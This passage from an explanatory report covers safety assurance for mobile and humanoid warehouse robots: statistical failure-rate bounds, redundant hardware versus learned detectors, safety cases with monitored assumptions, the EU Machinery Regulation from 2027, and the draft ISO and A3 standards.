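The smallest bound is the least useful because it applies to the simulated robot. With the same look-ahead, the real robot left its permitted corridor whichever backup it used. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the general trade-off: the accuracy of the model limits simulation, while the range of scenarios and the time available limit physical tests. Neither experiment included a sensor that delivers false data, so an engineer would have to test the effect of a wrong position reading separately.

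The trials also have to be independent and representative. Engineers who repeat one crossing 3,000 times with the same dummy in the same aisle learn little about the rest of the warehouse. If they spread the 3,000 trials evenly over 30 situations, each situation gets 100 trials and a bound of about 3%. The overall bound of 1 in 1,000 then holds only if the 30 situations occur equally often in real work.

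For failures per hour the rule is similar. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound is 3/T. The top grade, PL e, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so showing it by operation alone would take

3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a failure. That is about 3,400 years for one robot, or 3.4 years for 1,000 robots running day and night. If a single failure occurs on the way, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. An hour also counts as failure-free only if a later test confirms that the safety function was still working, because a hidden fault causes no incident until someone needs the function.

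### Why hardware can claim more

The PFHD, a safety function's calculated frequency of dangerous failures, comes from data on the parts and how the designer has connected them, since no manufacturer runs a safety function for 30 million hours before selling it.

A contactor wears out by switching, so a laboratory can switch it once a second and reach a million operations in 12 days. Suppose such tests give 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a contactor in the warehouse robot. That is 20 times too many for PL e. The designer therefore puts two contactors in series and tests both once a day. Both fail between two tests at a rate of about

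(2 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

If 2% of the failures have a cause that disables both contactors, those shared failures add 0.02 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 4 × 10⁻⁸. The total is still below 10⁻⁷, although nobody has observed the pair for more than a few weeks. Nearly all of the total comes from the shared failures, and the 2% is a judgement about the design that is much harder to measure than wear.

None of this carries over to a learned detector:

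- A contactor fails because it wears. A neural network misses a person because of what the camera shows, so its failure rate depends on how often difficult scenes occur, and two warehouses can have quite different rates.
- A laboratory can't speed up the test by repetition. Showing the network the same image a million times amounts to one trial.
- Two copies of the same network, given the same image, miss the same person.
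- Retraining produces a new part, and the old data may no longer apply to it.

A large fleet could in principle collect the evidence directly. PL d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating that takes 3 million hours without one, which 1,000 robots complete in 125 days. But the fleet would need a second, independent detector to record every person the network missed, including those who stepped aside in time. The network would also have to stay unchanged for those four months. With weekly retraining, the fleet collects only 168,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, that would only show a rate below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 18 times the limit.

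ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. For now, the cautious design is to let a learned detector trigger additional stops but not cancel any stop.

### An argument with monitored assumptions

A safety case combines the test results, calculations and bounds into a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim of safety to a particular configuration, range of tasks, environment, division of authority and body of evidence. It also proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for grading how strong a claim is, but these are not a certification scheme.

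One claim for the warehouse robot could be that it never drives into a person walking in an open aisle. The argument is that the scanner detects the person at the edge of a 3.28 m field (plus supplements), the brakes act within 0.3 s, and the robot stands still before the two meet. Each step rests on assumptions, and most of these can have a monitor of their own:

| Assumption | Monitor | Response if it no longer holds |
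|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more | Average deceleration over the last 25 stops | Lower the top speed, call a technician |
| The brakes act within 0.3 s | Time from the scanner's signal to the first drop in wheel speed | Lower the top speed, look for the delay |
| People walk at 1.6 m/s or less | Walking speeds in the scanner data, reviewed weekly | Lower the speed limit in that aisle |
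| The approved software is running | Signature check at every start | Robot doesn't start |
| Nobody is lying on the floor | None | Add a sensor, or have a named person accept the risk |

When an assumption fails, someone has to withdraw the claim that depends on it, even if no accident has happened. An assumption without a monitor, like the one in the last row, should be easy to find in the document.

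The rule against setting anything down within 3 m of a heater needs a separate claim, which assumes that the map of the heaters is correct. A person could monitor that assumption by walking through the warehouse with the map once a month.

The people who write safety cases usually want the machine to enter service, so they look for evidence that it is safe. A reviewer from outside the project should look for ways in which each step of the argument could be false. The reviewer can also assume that one test had gone badly and ask whether the conclusion would change, because if no result could change it, the argument doesn't depend on its evidence.

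### European law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. As consolidated in May 2026, it contains several requirements that affect monitoring at run time:

| Subject | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Arm outside the footprint | The machine's travel must depend on the safe position of such parts, unless this creates other risks | How quickly the machine must react if the arm moves during a drive |
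| People nearby | A mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both | How reliably, and whether this includes someone lying down |
| Lost power or network | No hazard may result, and nothing the machine holds may fall | How a robot that needs power to balance can comply |
| Remote supervision | The supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous situations, present or impending | How a machine can report a hazard it doesn't measure |
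| Machines that learn | They must stay within their defined task and movement space | What evidence is sufficient |
| Records | The machine must log safety software versions for five years and, if it learns, data on its safety decisions for one year | Which data are enough to reconstruct an accident |

Under the unusually strict rule on supervision, an autonomous mobile machine that needs a supervisory function may not operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area directly or indirectly and the protective devices are working. In the container example, a supervisor could order the robot away from the heater only after receiving an alert, and no sensor on the robot would trigger one.

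Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Union requires an outside assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for such systems built into a machine. An approved testing body must be involved in these cases, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) from an April meeting with the European Commission.

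It is less clear which learned detectors belong to the group, because the Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly evolves, but one that the manufacturer trained and then froze arguably doesn't, even though it can miss people for the same reasons.

Safety PLCs and scanners belong to another group. Their manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply officially recognised ("harmonised") standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In April the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the new Regulation.

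The legal threshold for a "substantial modification" is higher than the engineering threshold for a retest. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A weekly policy update that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't qualify, but it can still leave a monitor with an outdated threshold.

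### A gap until 2028

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation, and the change entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under the original AI Act, an AI system used as a safety component in a machine could have fallen under both laws. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

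The Commission has until August 2028 to make the addition, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The article argues that workers lose protection in the meantime because the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data and quality management no longer apply to the makers of these components. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, and the driver and safety representatives have no record they could use to find the cause.

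The article goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since the outside assessment and the one-year record of safety decisions are both aimed at AI systems. But the example does expose a weakness in the record provision, which gives the driver and the safety representative no access because the manufacturer has to enable the record only to prove conformity when a national authority asks.

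### Standards for mobile and self-balancing robots

R15.08, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), is the main US standard for industrial mobile robots. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 covers the manufacturer, Part 2 (2023) covers adapting robots to a site and operating fleets, and Part 3 (2026) covers the user's responsibilities. A3 reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes, so its text dates from 2020, before vision-language-action models existed.

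Part 1 requires risk to be acceptable within an operating environment that the manufacturer specifies, and it is intended mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to work with the robots. Someone writing a safety case can use that specification as a list of assumptions. The user still has to find out when the warehouse no longer matches it, for example because untrained temporary staff have started work.

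ISO is preparing an international counterpart, ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, which it listed as a working draft in June 2026. The draft excludes industrial trucks, which have their own standard, and robots that need active control to stay upright. Like the draft for self-balancing robots, it excludes explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads, so it may not cover the leaking container.

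ISO is writing a separate standard for robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, the stage after a working draft. This part covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover integrating the robot into a workplace. Carole Franklin, A3's director of standards development, told ZDNet Korea in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

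The requirements can still change before then. A company that puts a humanoid to work in 2027 will itself have to show that the robot's monitors detect when a stop would make it fall. Franklin notes that standards are voluntary but become binding in practice once customers or regulators ask for certification.
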